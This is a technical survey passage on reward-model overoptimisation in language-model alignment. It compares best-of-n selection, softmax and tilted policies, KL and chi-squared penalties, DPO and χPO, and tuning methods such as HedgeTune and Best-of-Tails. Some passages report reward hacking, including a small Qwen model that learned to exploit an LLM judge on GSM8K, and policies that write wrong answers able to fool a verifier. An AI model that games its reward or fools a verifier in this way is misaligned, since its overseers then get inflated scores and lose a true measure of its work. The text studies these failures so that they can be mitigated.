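Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, identify exactly when best-of-n and tilting produce the same policy. For continuous scores and n of at least 2, it happens only if the score of an answer at percentile u is

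r̂ = b + ((n − 1)/β) · log u,

where b is the highest possible score. Then e^(β r̂) is proportional to u^(n−1), which is the factor by which best-of-n reweights the reference policy. Best-of-n is therefore always a tilted policy on some scale, namely one that scores answers by the logarithm of their percentile, with β = n − 1. The contrast between a hard and a soft choice is partly a contrast between scales for the same ranking.

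A real model has a finite set of possible answers, so the match is only approximate. For d equally likely answers with scores on this scale, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find that the divergence between the two policies is about n/(8(n − 2)d²) when n is at least 4. With 100 answers and n = 10, the divergence is less than 0.00002.

On ordinary scales, the two rules can also converge for long texts. Yang and colleagues prove this for texts whose m tokens are independent and whose score is the sum of the token scores, provided the number of candidates grows as e^(mδ), where δ is the KL divergence allowed per token. In their example, with texts of ten symbols from an alphabet of three, best-of-3 already uses the symbols in almost the same average proportions as the tilted policy.

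Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to texts in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones and the score is a sum over neighbouring positions. They show that the divergence per token between the two policies shrinks to zero as the text gets longer. The total divergence can still grow, though more slowly than the text, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policies choose similar whole answers. The number of candidates required also becomes large, reaching about 22,000 for a 1,000-token answer at a KL divergence of 0.01 per token. Reward models that score an argument as a whole don't satisfy the theorem's assumption that scores are additive.

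*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives an approximation for finite n. Under strong assumptions, it treats best-of-n as a tilted policy whose inverse temperature is

β ≈ (1/σ) · [√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n))],

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The expression in brackets is a standard approximation for the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With σ = 1, β is 1.6 for n = 16 and 3.1 for n = 1,024, so n must grow enormously to have the effect of a modest increase in β.

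The approximation captures the typical score but not the spread. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the winner of best-of-16 has a mean score of 1.77 and a standard deviation of about 0.54. A tilted policy with the same mean keeps the original standard deviation of 1, so it returns a score above 4 about 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.05% for best-of-16. Tilting on raw scores can therefore produce extreme scores far more often than best-of-n at the same average proxy reward, which is dangerous if extreme scores are mostly errors.

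### Slightly softening a small pool

Soft best-of-n matches the tilted policy only when the pool of candidates is unlimited. With only a few candidates, it is a different rule, and it can do slightly better than either best-of-n or tilting.

When β is large, the softmax rarely departs from the maximum unless the two leading candidates have nearly equal scores. If the gap between them is g, it returns the runner-up with a probability of about 1/(1 + e^(βg)). The density of having both leaders near percentile u is n(n − 1)·u^(n−2), and switching from the leader to the runner-up changes the true reward by about −g · Q′(u), where Q(u) is again the average true reward at percentile u. Integrating over g, and then by parts over u, gives the approximate change in true reward for n of at least 3:

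(π²/12) · n(n − 1)/β² · (R_{n−2} − Q(1)).

R_{n−2} is the expected true reward of best-of-(n − 2), and Q(1) is the true reward at the top of the ranking. So a little softening helps if the top-ranked answers have a lower true reward than best-of-(n − 2) gets on average, and hurts if they have a higher one.

In the example with the worthless top tenth, Q(1) is 0 and a single draw earns 0.405, so softening best-of-3 helps. The formula is accurate only for very large β, but a fuller calculation gives a peak of about 0.496 near β = 13. Best-of-3 earns 0.492 and no other n does better, so smoothing here improves on what reducing n can achieve. It sometimes selects a runner-up just below the 90th percentile instead of a narrow winner just above it.

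The improvement of 0.004 is tiny. An engineer has to set both n and β to get it, and a poor choice of β can lose more than 0.004.

### True reward plotted against KL divergence

Khalaf and colleagues plot true reward against KL divergence for both hard and soft selection in a constructed example. The true reward is proportional to u^12 · (1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. It peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The true reward of best-of-n is then proportional to

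n/((n + 12)(n + 13)),

which is highest at n = 12 and n = 13, where it equals 0.68. Working out the same integral for the tilted policy gives a peak of 0.67, at about β = 13.5. Both peaks occur at a KL divergence of about 1.6, so tilting again offers no advantage.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with pools of 1 to 80 candidates and a wide range of β. They describe its trade-off between true reward and KL divergence as competitive with that of best-of-n. Smoothing can correct for a pool that is too large, but they show that soft best-of-n can't reach the peak true reward when the pool is too small, because no value of β makes it sharper than best-of-n with the same candidates.

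Their experiments with trained proxies support the same conclusion, since a well-chosen β only matched the peak reached with a well-chosen n. Those results plot true reward against the number of candidates, so we can't tell from them which rule is better at equal KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues fitted the same formula to the peaks of both methods. This does not show which method performed better, because two methods can follow the same formula and have peaks of different heights.

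Curves for trained policies are a less direct test. As Gao and colleagues point out, training can change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases its KL divergence without raising the proxy or gold score. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour considerably while adding little KL divergence. Selection rules that reweight answers only by their score avoid the first problem, so comparing best-of-n with tilting at equal KL divergence is more informative than comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning.

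Low KL divergence may also limit side effects. The *BoNBoN* paper reports that a model trained to imitate best-of-n had a high win rate, with little change in attributes that the training wasn't meant to affect. This is a reason to prefer methods that achieve a given improvement with less KL divergence, even when the scores are accurate. However, limiting side effects doesn't protect against errors in how the intended attribute is scored.

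### A fixed pool of candidates

Soft best-of-n has two practical advantages. An engineer can vary β continuously, whereas n must be a whole number. The engineer can also change β after drawing the candidates, so a service that always generates 50 answers in parallel could use a low β for questions where the reward model is unreliable and a high β elsewhere.

Neither attraction requires a softmax. Choosing best-of-2 half the time and best-of-3 the other half gives an intermediate strength, and Best-of-Poisson varies continuously by design. To get the effect of a smaller n from a fixed pool of N answers, the system can pick k of them at random and return the best of those. The answer ranked j-th in the pool then wins with probability

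C(N − j, k − 1)/C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 50 and k = 3, the top-ranked answer wins 6% of the time, and in the example with the worthless top tenth the expected true reward is exactly that of best-of-3, 0.492. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues already use averages over such subsets to estimate the results of best-of-n at many values of n from one pool.

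Either method wastes candidates if the pool serves no other purpose. Best-of-3 gets the same result from three answers that the subset method gets from fifty. Both methods also add randomness after the scores are known, so the system can return different answers from the same pool. This makes failures harder to reproduce unless the system records its random choices.

Unlike picking the best answer from a random subset, softmax selection is sensitive to the size of the gaps between scores. In the sea-water example, with scores of 2.0, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2, a softmax at β = 1 chooses the top answer 45% of the time. Picking two of the four at random and returning the better one chooses it 50% of the time. Raising the top score from 2.0 to 6.0 would increase the softmax's rate to 98% and leave the subset method's at 50%.

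This sensitivity helps when larger gaps reflect clearer preferences, as they do when a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scores answers similar to its training data. But in the earlier example with occasional wild errors, an answer that scored 6 was worth far less than one that scored 4, so softmax on raw scores would give the most weight to the answers with the least reliable scores. A method that uses only ranks would be safer there.

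## Whether KL penalties prevent overoptimisation in training

Best-of-n and softmax selection can return only answers sampled from π_ref. Reinforcement learning updates the policy using the scores of its own answers, so after enough updates the policy may mostly produce text that π_ref would almost never produce. The KL penalty is the usual safeguard, but researchers disagree about whether it improves the answers or merely has the same effect as stopping training sooner.

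### How the penalty enters the reward

Ouyang and colleagues trained their models with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model scores only finished answers, so the score arrives at the last token. The KL penalty, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, usually applies to every token. Token y_t costs

(1/β) · [log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens)].

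A token with a probability of 50% under the policy and 10% under π_ref reduces the reward by 1.6/β, while a token that is less likely under the policy than under π_ref increases it. Over a whole answer, these adjustments add up to the log-ratio penalty in Stiennon and colleagues' reward.

An entropy bonus can also work token by token, but it does not depend on π_ref. Suppose that in an answer about salt, π_ref almost always follows "sodium" with "chloride" and writes "banana" one time in a million. If a policy writes "banana" 1% of the time, an entropy bonus adds 0.056/β to its objective, whereas a KL penalty subtracts 0.082/β. Soft best-of-n avoids this problem because it samples its candidates from π_ref, whereas in training the samples come from the policy itself.

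### An idealised model of training

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified policy that chooses among fixed good and bad answers, with updates so small that training becomes a continuous process. The KL penalty pulls the log-odds of a bad answer towards their value under π_ref, at a rate proportional to the difference. If training has already made bad answers rarer than they were under π_ref, the penalty makes them more common again.

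The same kind of update shows what the penalty does to a policy that learns from scores. For any two answers, let L be the log of the ratio of their probabilities, L_ref its value under π_ref, and Δ the difference between their scores. Then L changes at the rate

Δ − (L − L_ref)/β.

If training starts at π_ref, the solution after time t is

L − L_ref = β(1 − e^(−t/β)) · Δ.

This holds for every pair of answers, so at time t the policy is a tilted policy with inverse temperature β(1 − e^(−t/β)). Without a penalty, the inverse temperature is t. Both runs therefore pass through the same policies in the same order, but the penalised run slows down as its inverse temperature approaches β. At any KL divergence both runs reach, they have the same true reward, so the penalty has the same effect as early stopping.

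Real training can miss the tilted optimum. The policy learns only from answers it generates. Suppose π_ref generates a certain answer once in a million attempts, and that answer scores 1 while all others score 0. The tilted policy with β = 14 returns it 55% of the time, but a training run that samples 100,000 answers will probably never sample it. Missing the answer is harmful if it is excellent but helpful if the proxy overrates it. The policy also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that helps on one prompt can change answers to others. Engineers may also stop training before the policy has converged.

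*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a penalty still limits how far such a run can go. Training starts at π_ref, where the KL divergence is zero, so KL/β can't exceed the gain in proxy reward as long as the updates never lower the penalised objective. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence is therefore at most β. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of writing an answer that fools the verifier can then rise by at most √(β/2). For this bound to guarantee a rise of at most 10 percentage points, β must be at most 0.02, which means a penalty weight (1/β) of at least 50. The weights in the experiments below are mostly between 0.001 and 0.2, where the bound is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. The penalty also limits only the size of the change, not its direction.

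### Gao and colleagues' penalty experiment

In 2022 Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty weights, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalised runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence but levelled off earlier, which the researchers called "akin to early stopping". Because the penalty only widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, they set it to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

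The idealised model predicts part of this. When scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the KL divergence of a tilted policy is β²s²/2, so without a penalty it should grow with the square of training time, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw. The model does not predict the higher proxy score. Some of PPO's KL divergence probably comes from changes that do not increase reward, and the penalty discourages them. It is more surprising that the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in true reward, since in the earlier Gaussian example half of any increase in score reflects an increase in true reward.

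Gao and colleagues had seen some evidence that the result was particularly sensitive to training settings, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version, so even the runs with no KL penalty were somewhat constrained. This limit appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers did not know why. They tested the penalty with only one policy size and one reward model size.

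Coste and colleagues' results fit this picture, since the weight of 0.2 that a single reward model needed also held performance back.

Early stopping is still useful, but an engineer who can't measure true reward doesn't know when to stop. A KL penalty makes the policy settle at some distance from the initial policy. The penalty's weight determines that distance, and the engineer can't work out the right weight from the penalty itself.

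Fresh labels might help more. Suppose engineers retrain the reward model k times on the current policy's answers, and the policy covers a distance d/k in each round (d is the square root of the KL divergence). If the coefficients a and b of the reinforcement learning law stay the same in every round and distances add up, the gain in gold score becomes

d(a − b · log d + b · log k).

Four rounds would add 1.39·b·d to the gain. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it.

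### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the tilted policy, which expresses an answer's score as (1/β)(log[π/π_ref] + log Z). Inserting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels Z and leaves

−log σ((1/β) · [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]),

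where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Two related methods apply other losses to the same difference x: IPO uses (x − 1)², and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − x). The derivation of DPO assumes a KL penalty, so one might expect the method to resist overoptimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reported that KL penalties do not prevent overoptimisation. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using three direct alignment losses and seven penalty weights. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models were often at their best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest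 model moved furthest from π_ref and deteriorated almost immediately. Of the three losses, IPO was the most resistant to overoptimisation, and its largest model showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning, d(a − b · log d), fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the law for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which formula is right.

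A version of DPO that penalises long answers also overoptimised, possibly more than the original. An engineer could not detect the decline from the training statistics, because among models of the same size, accuracy on the preference data had no clear relationship with the quality of the summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to DPO's loss, which constrains only the relative probabilities of answers that appear in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. If π_ref gives the answers probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely. A policy with probabilities of 0.5%, 0.5% and 99% therefore has the same loss as π_ref, although its KL divergence from π_ref is 4.5. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning would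 lower the policy's reward for writing the third answer, but DPO never samples that answer, so nothing in its loss pushes the answer's probability back down.

In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data, though the results varied a lot between runs. The DPO results are therefore mainly evidence against relying on a KL term that the loss doesn't enforce, and only indirect evidence against the KL penalty in PPO.

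### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Before they developed InferenceTimePessimism, some of the same researchers had built a coverage penalty into DPO. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace log z in the loss, where z is the ratio π/π_ref, with

z + log z.

In this method, called χPO, the new term z comes from the coverage (or chi-squared) penalty. The logarithm has to stay because, with that penalty alone, the policy can give an answer zero probability, and then its score can't be recovered from the policy.

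The change penalises large probability ratios more heavily. Suppose β = 1, and the data indicate that one answer should score 5 points more than another whose probability hasn't changed. DPO has to make the better answer about 148 times as likely as under π_ref, while χPO has to make it only about 4.5 times as likely. As with InferenceTimePessimism, the cap on how much more likely an answer can become grows linearly with 1/β instead of exponentially.

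In an example adapted from the paper, a safe answer has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up half of π_ref's output. A bad answer, with a true reward of 0, appears once in 2,000 draws on average and is missing from the data. The learned score is 0.5 for the safe answer and 1 for the bad one. Nearly all other answers have a true reward and a learned score of 0. At β = 20, the tilted policy, which DPO aims for, returns the bad answer 96% of the time, while χPO's optimum returns it 0.5% of the time. Lowering β makes the tilted policy return the bad answer less often, but it then returns more of the other worthless answers. Even at its best setting, near β = 7, its average true reward is 0.03 below that of always giving the safe answer, compared with 0.003 below for χPO's optimum at β = 20.

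Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for χPO. With M comparisons, its true reward falls short of any target policy's by at most a constant times

√(C_* · log(|Π|/δ)/M).

Here C_* is the target's coverage, |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The result assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a network that can represent the optimal policy. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coverage of any policy the network could represent, which may be enormous. But if rewards lie between 0 and R, the constant for χPO grows as e^(2R), a factor of about 22,000 when R = 5, so the theorem is more useful for predicting how the loss scales than for estimating its size. The best β also depends on C_*, and the researchers don't know how to choose β from data.

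Their experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline.

| Penalty weight (1/β) | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

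When the penalty is weak, DPO collapses but χPO doesn't. However, the same weight restrains χPO more strongly, so rows with equal weights don't show the two methods at equal amounts of optimisation. At their best settings, the methods differ by 0.7 points, which is less than the standard error of either figure. χPO also got worse after four passes at the larger weight. Its advantage here is that it degrades much less than DPO when the weight is badly chosen or training runs too long.

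### Penalties on where the policy ends up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a different justification for a coverage penalty. It measures the proxy's quality by its correlation ρ with true reward under the reference policy, and counts optimisation as reward hacking only if it lowers true reward below the reference policy's level. A policy can therefore be optimised well past the point where true reward peaks without counting as reward hacking.

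Express gains in standard deviations of each reward under π_ref. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the coverage minus one. The proof needs only the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. After both rewards are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the part of the proxy that true reward doesn't explain has variance 1 − ρ², and a new policy can raise its average by at most the square root in the formula.

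In the earlier Gaussian example, ρ is 0.71. The formula guarantees best-of-4 a gain of at least 0.32, and the actual gain is 0.73. For best-of-16, the guaranteed gain is −0.20, but the actual gain is 1.25. The bound can certify a modest improvement, but it stops guaranteeing any gain long before true reward stops rising. The theory also sets the penalty's weight in proportion to √(1 − ρ²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a follow-up, notes that this keeps the policy closer to the reference when the proxy is less reliable.

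Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the policy's occupancy measure, the distribution of situations it encounters and actions it takes over time. An ordinary KL penalty compares only the choices made in each situation, and small differences in those choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy under the ordinary penalty, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

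The occupancy measure is hard to calculate, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. That network's output estimates the log of the probability ratio, and PPO subtracts a penalty based on it from the proxy reward. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs at the best penalty weight. The first and third columns are in thousands.

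| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 |
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

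Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred in training without one. In the glucose task, almost all the gain came from penalising changes in occupancy rather than actions, and the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered little. The language model gives one answer to one prompt, so action and occupancy penalties are the same for it. In that test, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the variation between the KL runs. The researchers chose each penalty's weight by true reward, as in many tests of smoothing, so the table shows how well each penalty can work when the right strength is already known. Occupancy should matter more for language models that act over many steps, but these experiments did not include one.

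### Dropping the penalty for rewards that rules can check

Many systems now learn from rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of GLM-4.5 and OLMo omitted the KL penalty for such rewards. The penalty slows training and may not improve the result, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that omitting it is risky when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a language model acting as judge.

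Experiments with checkable rewards suggest a small KL penalty makes little difference. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed the penalty from several versions of GRPO, an algorithm that rewards each answer relative to others for the same question, and found a relatively small effect on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a penalty weight of 0.001 preserved a model's ability to solve problems on its own, while a weight of 0.1 reduced that ability by more than five percentage points compared with GRPO without the penalty.

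The tilted optimum doesn't explain that loss. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β. A weight of 0.1 means β = 10, which would turn a 1% success rate into 99.6%. The penalty probably did its harm by slowing or diverting the training run, which is another sign that real runs don't reach the optimum. (GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of answers, so the effective β may differ.)

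In theory, even a tiny KL penalty can help when the reward is a pass/fail check. Every answer that passes gets the same reward, so without a penalty, a policy that writes only wrong answers that pass earns as much as one that writes only correct answers. With a penalty, the optimum is the tilted policy, which keeps passing answers in the same proportions as under π_ref. This protects true quality only if π_ref rarely writes wrong answers that pass.

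Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising the size of the training gradient instead of KL divergence. The gradient is large when a slight change in the policy causes a large change in reward. They argue that true reward should change smoothly between similar answers, so a sudden jump in the proxy probably reflects an error. To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions.

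In one run, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to exploit a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on GSM8K, even though the judge was given the correct answers. The gradient grew as true reward collapsed, and the new penalty prevented both. The paper reports that this penalty also outperformed a KL penalty, both with learned reward models and with rule-based mathematics rewards. The paper's theory assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. The theory also doesn't rule out broad, flat errors, such as a reward model that steadily overrates longer answers.

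The same paper tested reference resets, which periodically replace π_ref in the KL penalty with the current policy, and found higher reward accuracy and better summaries. If each stage reached its optimum, k stages would multiply π_ref by e^(kβ r̂), as would one run with a penalty k times weaker. So any advantage over weakening the penalty must come from the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to the flatter regions that training reaches with resets.

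### Imitating best-of-n

A model can also learn to imitate best-of-n. The system draws n answers to each of many prompts and trains the model on the highest-scoring answer to each. A perfect imitation would match best-of-n's true reward and KL divergence with a single draw, and no answer could become more than n times as likely as before. This fits the *BoNBoN* paper's report of a high win rate with few side effects, but it also means that imitation copies best-of-n's mistakes.

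The cap disappears if engineers repeat the process, drawing candidates from the new model each time. The winner's percentile in best-of-n falls below u with probability uⁿ. If m candidates come from a model that imitates best-of-n, all of them fall below u with probability u^(nm), so picking the best of them is equivalent to best-of-nm. Two rounds of best-of-16 are therefore equivalent to best-of-256, and three to best-of-4,096.

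With the proxy whose top 0.1% of answers are worthless, true reward would be 0.93 after the first round, 0.77 after the second and 0.02 after the third. Each round uses at most 16 candidates per prompt, so it is easy to underestimate the total amount of optimisation. Drawing every round's candidates from the original π_ref stops the optimisation from compounding, but then further rounds can only improve how well the model imitates the selected answers.

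## Whether the right amount of smoothing can be found without the true reward

Every rule that limits optimisation has a setting for how strongly it favours high scores, and the best setting depends on errors that the scores don't show. Suppose two tasks produce the same proxy scores. In the first task, an answer's true reward equals its proxy percentile. In the second, this holds only up to the 90th percentile, and every answer above that has a true reward of zero. Best-of-n keeps improving with n in the first task but peaks at n = 3 in the second. A procedure that uses only the scores has to choose the same n for both.

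*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. For a fixed number of candidates, one value of β works best, and that value is lower when the reward model differs more from the true target. This difference can't be measured from the proxy scores. Aouad and colleagues recommend a limit on KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the amount of preference data, but the exact limit depends on how much of the data is relevant to the prompt.

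### Tuning with a sample of true rewards

HedgeTune, the procedure that Khalaf and colleagues use to set the strength of selection, gets the missing information from a sample of answers with known true rewards. These labels could come from a language model acting as a judge, or from a stronger reward model that costs too much to run on every answer. The engineer collects them once, and HedgeTune then takes three steps:

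1. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the scores in the sample.
2. Estimate how the expected true reward changes as the rule's setting increases.
3. Search for the setting where this slope is zero.

For best-of-n, the slope is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du,

where Q(u) is again the average true reward at percentile u. The factor 1 + n·log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Raising n therefore moves probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it. At n = 10, the dividing line is at about the 90th percentile. HedgeTune treats n as a continuous number and rounds the result. In the task with the worthless top tenth, the slope is zero at n = 2.6, which rounds to the correct answer of 3.

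Best-of-Poisson has a similar condition. The average of Q(u) · (u − 1 + u/(1 + μu)) over the answers the rule returns must be zero.

For soft best-of-n, start with one set of candidates. Candidate i has percentile u_i and softmax probability p_i, and ū is the average percentile under those probabilities. Differentiating the softmax formula shows that p_i changes with β at the rate p_i(u_i − ū). The expected true reward therefore changes at the rate

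Σ p_i · Q(u_i) · (u_i − ū),

which is the covariance between true reward and percentile under the softmax. At the best β, this covariance is zero when averaged over many sets of candidates. If it is positive, the higher-scoring candidates are still better on average among those the rule is likely to choose, so β should be higher.

The same formula works with raw scores instead of percentiles. Suppose the four sea-water answers, which scored 2.0, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2, have true rewards of 0.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. The covariance is 0.035 at β = 1 and −0.021 at β = 5. It is zero at about β = 1.5, where the expected true reward peaks at 0.65.

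A standard numerical method such as bisection can find the setting where the slope is zero. It starts with two settings where the slope has opposite signs, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half of the interval in which the sign changes. In soft best-of-n, the covariance also approaches zero as β becomes very large and the softmax puts all its probability on one candidate, so a search that looks only for a small slope could stop there instead of at the optimum.

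The result depends heavily on which answers are labelled. For the proxy that ranks answers perfectly except for a worthless top 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no worthless ones, in which case HedgeTune would recommend as many candidates as possible. Labelling 100 winners of best-of-1,024 instead would reveal about 64 worthless answers. Khalaf and colleagues had true rewards for every candidate in their experiments, so their results don't show how few labels would be enough.

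### Using the labels to correct the scores

The same labels could also improve the scores. In the sea-water example, the best softmax gives a reward of 0.65, but always returning the second answer would give 1.0. For a new question whose candidates are unlabelled, the engineer can use the estimated curve Q(u) to return the candidate whose percentile has the highest expected true reward.

Ranking candidates by Q(u) instead of u can give a much higher true reward. In Khalaf and colleagues' constructed example, where true reward peaks at about the 92nd percentile, HedgeTune selects best-of-12, which gives a true reward of 0.68. Ranking 50 candidates by Q(u) would give about 0.98.

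Estimating a whole curve takes more labels than choosing one number, so tuning may be safer when labels are very scarce. But even a rough correction can help if the error is large. In the task where the top-scoring tenth of answers is worthless, ten labelled answers from above the 90th percentile would be enough to show that the system should discard such answers.

Researchers can also use labels to combine the proxy with other signals. Wang and colleagues do this with a weighted pool, which extends HedgeTune from one setting to several weights. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used about a hundred labels to remove biases from a language-model judge and calibrate its probabilities. Training on this judge's rewards raised a model's score on MATH-500 by 4.65 points, as much as training on the correct answers did. The calibration failed on problems that the model mostly got wrong, and there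 the judge's rewards were less useful than the correct answers.

### Setting the strength from the shape of the scores

Hsu and colleagues' method, Best-of-Tails, uses no true rewards when selecting an answer. It adjusts how cautiously it selects for each prompt, based on the distribution of the highest proxy scores. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so it first divides them by the highest possible score.

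The method assumes that the share of answers within a distance g of the maximum is about g^(1/κ). If κ is 0.5, only 0.01% of answers score above 0.99, but if κ is 4, 32% do. The system estimates κ from the K highest scores, where K is about √n, with a standard formula called the Hill estimator:

κ̂ = (1/K) · Σ log[(1 − r̂₍K+1₎)/(1 − r̂₍i₎)].

Here r̂₍i₎ is the i-th highest score, and the sum runs from 1 to K. Suppose the five highest of 16 scores are 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88. Then K = 4 and κ̂ = 0.54. If the five highest are instead 0.50, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.40, κ̂ is 0.10.

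The estimate determines a number α between 1 and 2:

α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts. Finally, the system draws one candidate with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) · β r̂]^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, these weights become the softmax's exponential weights, and at α = 2 they are linear in the score. At β = 10, a candidate scoring 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0 when α is close to 1, 36 times when α is 1.5, and 11 times when α is 2. The weights come from penalising the Tsallis divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence (α approaching 1) and the chi-squared divergence (α = 2).

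Hsu and colleagues call a distribution with a large κ heavy-tailed. They argue for caution when κ is large and for sharper selection when it is small, because high-scoring answers are then rare and hard to find. *Catastrophic Goodhart* uses "heavy-tailed" differently, for scores or errors that have no upper limit and a few enormous values. Scores between 0 and 1 can't be heavy-tailed in that sense, so that paper's theorem is no evidence that a large κ is dangerous.

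Coverage suggests that the danger may lie at small κ instead. With β = 10, the tilted policy has a coverage of about 28 when κ is 0.2, but only 1.5 when κ is 5, because so many answers already score near the maximum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the policy's scores can overstate true reward by up to 5.3 times the proxy's root-mean-square error when κ is 0.2, compared with 1.2 times when κ is 5. Yet Best-of-Tails selects more sharply when κ is 0.2. The paper's formulas for small κ treat distortion as mild, but they hold only if κβ is much less than 1. Some of its tests used β = 100, so κ would have to be far below 0.01 for the formulas to apply.

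### How Best-of-Tails compared with fixed rules

Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three language models and up to 1,024 candidates per question. They used the benchmarks and four reward models that Huang and colleagues had used for InferenceTimePessimism. In many settings, best-of-n and softmax selection lost accuracy at large n, while the pessimistic rule with linear weights stopped improving early.

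Best-of-Tails beat all the fixed rules in some settings, such as Mistral-7B on MATH with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. With a Llama model and a Llama-based reward model on MMLU, it did about as well as best-of-n. With Gemma on GSM8K, it behaved like the pessimistic rule. On AlpacaFarm, it neither declined like the sharper rules nor levelled off early like the pessimistic one.

The pessimistic rule may have been at a disadvantage because Hsu and colleagues' formula leaves out the threshold that Huang and colleagues subtract from every score. For four equally likely answers that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the original rule at β = 100 always returns the first. Linear weights without the threshold return it only 37% of the time, and increasing β never raises this above 38%. A rule that can't favour the best answer more strongly than this will stop improving early even when the scores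 are accurate.

Best-of-Tails also has its own settings. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that κ₀ and K need validation and that κ̂ can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates. An engineer must also choose β and the highest possible score, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not set. Doubling the assumed maximum in the first example above would halve every score and reduce κ̂ from 0.54 to 0.04, although the answers and their ranking would stay the same. Using the median for κ₀ partly compensates for this.

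### What the scores can reveal about their errors

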